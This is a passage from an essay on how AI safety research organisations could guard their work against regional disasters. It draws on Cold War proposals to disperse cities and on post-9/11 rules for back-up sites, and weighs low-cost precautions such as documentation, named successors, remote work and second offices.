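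Choosing a city for recruitment can also provide protection against a regional catastrophe at no extra cost, but how much protection depends on the city. Seattle has its own earthquakes and would be a target in a general war. Toronto is away from the Bay Area's faults and is probably a less likely target. Singapore is far from any war between NATO and Russia, but it imports nearly all its food and would suffer badly in a nuclear winter. When two cities look equally good for recruitment, disaster risk is a reasonable way to choose between them.

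### Two older decisions about distance

In April 1946, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published *Dispersal of Cities and Industries* by the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller. They argued that the atomic bomb had made big cities too dangerous, and that the United States should spread their people and factories among many smaller settlements. They knew this would take many years and an enormous amount of money, but thought leaving the cities as they were would be worse.

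No government attempted anything on that scale. In 1951 President Truman adopted a far weaker policy that encouraged companies to build new defence factories away from industrial centres but left existing factories where they were. Politicians from the established industrial regions opposed even that, because they expected to lose jobs. The hydrogen bomb, which Teller did more than almost anyone to promote, then weakened the case for dispersal. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful wrecks buildings about ten times as far away, so a distance that would have saved a factory in 1946 was no longer enough.

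Americans did spread out into suburbs in those years, but mostly because cars, new highways and cheap mortgages let them have a house with a garden. The suburbs gave some protection against the small bombs of the 1940s, and almost nobody had to be persuaded to move there. Dispersing only for safety had meant giving up something people valued for a benefit they would probably never see.

American financial regulators faced a smaller version of the problem after 11 September 2001. The attack disabled the offices of several large firms in lower Manhattan, and some firms' back-up sites were so close that they also lost power or telephone lines. In 2002 the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and other agencies asked the industry to comment on draft standards, including whether to require a minimum distance, perhaps 200 to 300 miles, between a firm's main site and its back-up.

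The final *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices to Strengthen the Resilience of the U.S. Financial System*, published in April 2003, sets no minimum distance. Firms had told the agencies that two data centres could stay exactly synchronized only over much shorter distances, and that moving skilled staff so far away would be expensive and disruptive. The agencies accepted that firms had good reasons to keep their operations close to the markets and their headquarters, and didn't ask any to leave New York.

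The regulators said a firm's back-up site should be far enough away that the same event wouldn't disable both sites, but they didn't specify a distance. The back-up site therefore shouldn't depend on the same power, water, transport or telephone networks, and the firm should be able to run it if none of its usual staff could get there. The most important clearing firms, which complete trades on behalf of others, were to aim to resume work within two hours.

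That condition suits AI safety better than a minimum distance in miles. An office in Oakland would not meet it as a back-up for one in San Francisco, but an office in Boston easily would for earthquakes. The regulators were also dealing with a few dozen firms whose failure could freeze the financial system by the next morning. Hardly anyone outside the field would notice if AI safety research stopped for two weeks, which is a reason to ask less of it than the regulators asked of those firms.

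### Cheaper precautions

An organisation can reduce the harm from a disaster without asking anyone to move. Most ways of doing this are also useful in ordinary years, which matters because the insurance alone is worth little.

Good notes on methods help far more with ordinary staff turnover than with a regional disaster. Suppose they let a new researcher reach full speed a year sooner, which saves half a year of work each time someone takes over a post. With a 0.2% yearly chance of disaster, the notes save an average of about two hours a year per post after disasters. If one researcher in ten changes jobs each year, they save about 100 hours a year per post through ordinary turnover. An organisation that keeps good records for ordinary departures therefore already has nearly all of what it would need to replace staff after a disaster. It only has to store the records somewhere other than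 the office and include things people don't usually write down, such as which experiments failed and why.

A director can name a successor for the leader of each research programme in an afternoon, choosing people who live in another region. The successors must know about the plan and have access to the code, computing accounts and funders. Two organisations in different cities could also agree to look after each other's work, which would suit non-profits too small to have staff elsewhere.

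Staff who are prepared to work remotely can keep working after an earthquake if they can get to a place with electricity. The pandemic showed that most AI researchers can work remotely. The obstacle is more likely to be a server under someone's desk or a security rule that allows access only from the office, though a company that keeps unreleased models on restricted machines may have good reasons for such a rule. Working from elsewhere for a week each year would reveal these problems, and an organisation could combine it with a conference its staff were already attending.

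A second office is the most expensive of these measures and makes sense mainly for organisations that want one for hiring. How they divide the work matters as much as where the office is. Having one distant teammate reduced the feedback the software engineers received, which suggests keeping each team together in one city. An institute with two interpretability teams could put one in Berkeley and one in London, each able to carry on alone as Cantor Fitzgerald's London staff did, and would lose little daily contact within either team. An institute with a single team of six would do better to leave it where it is and build ties with a similar team abroad.
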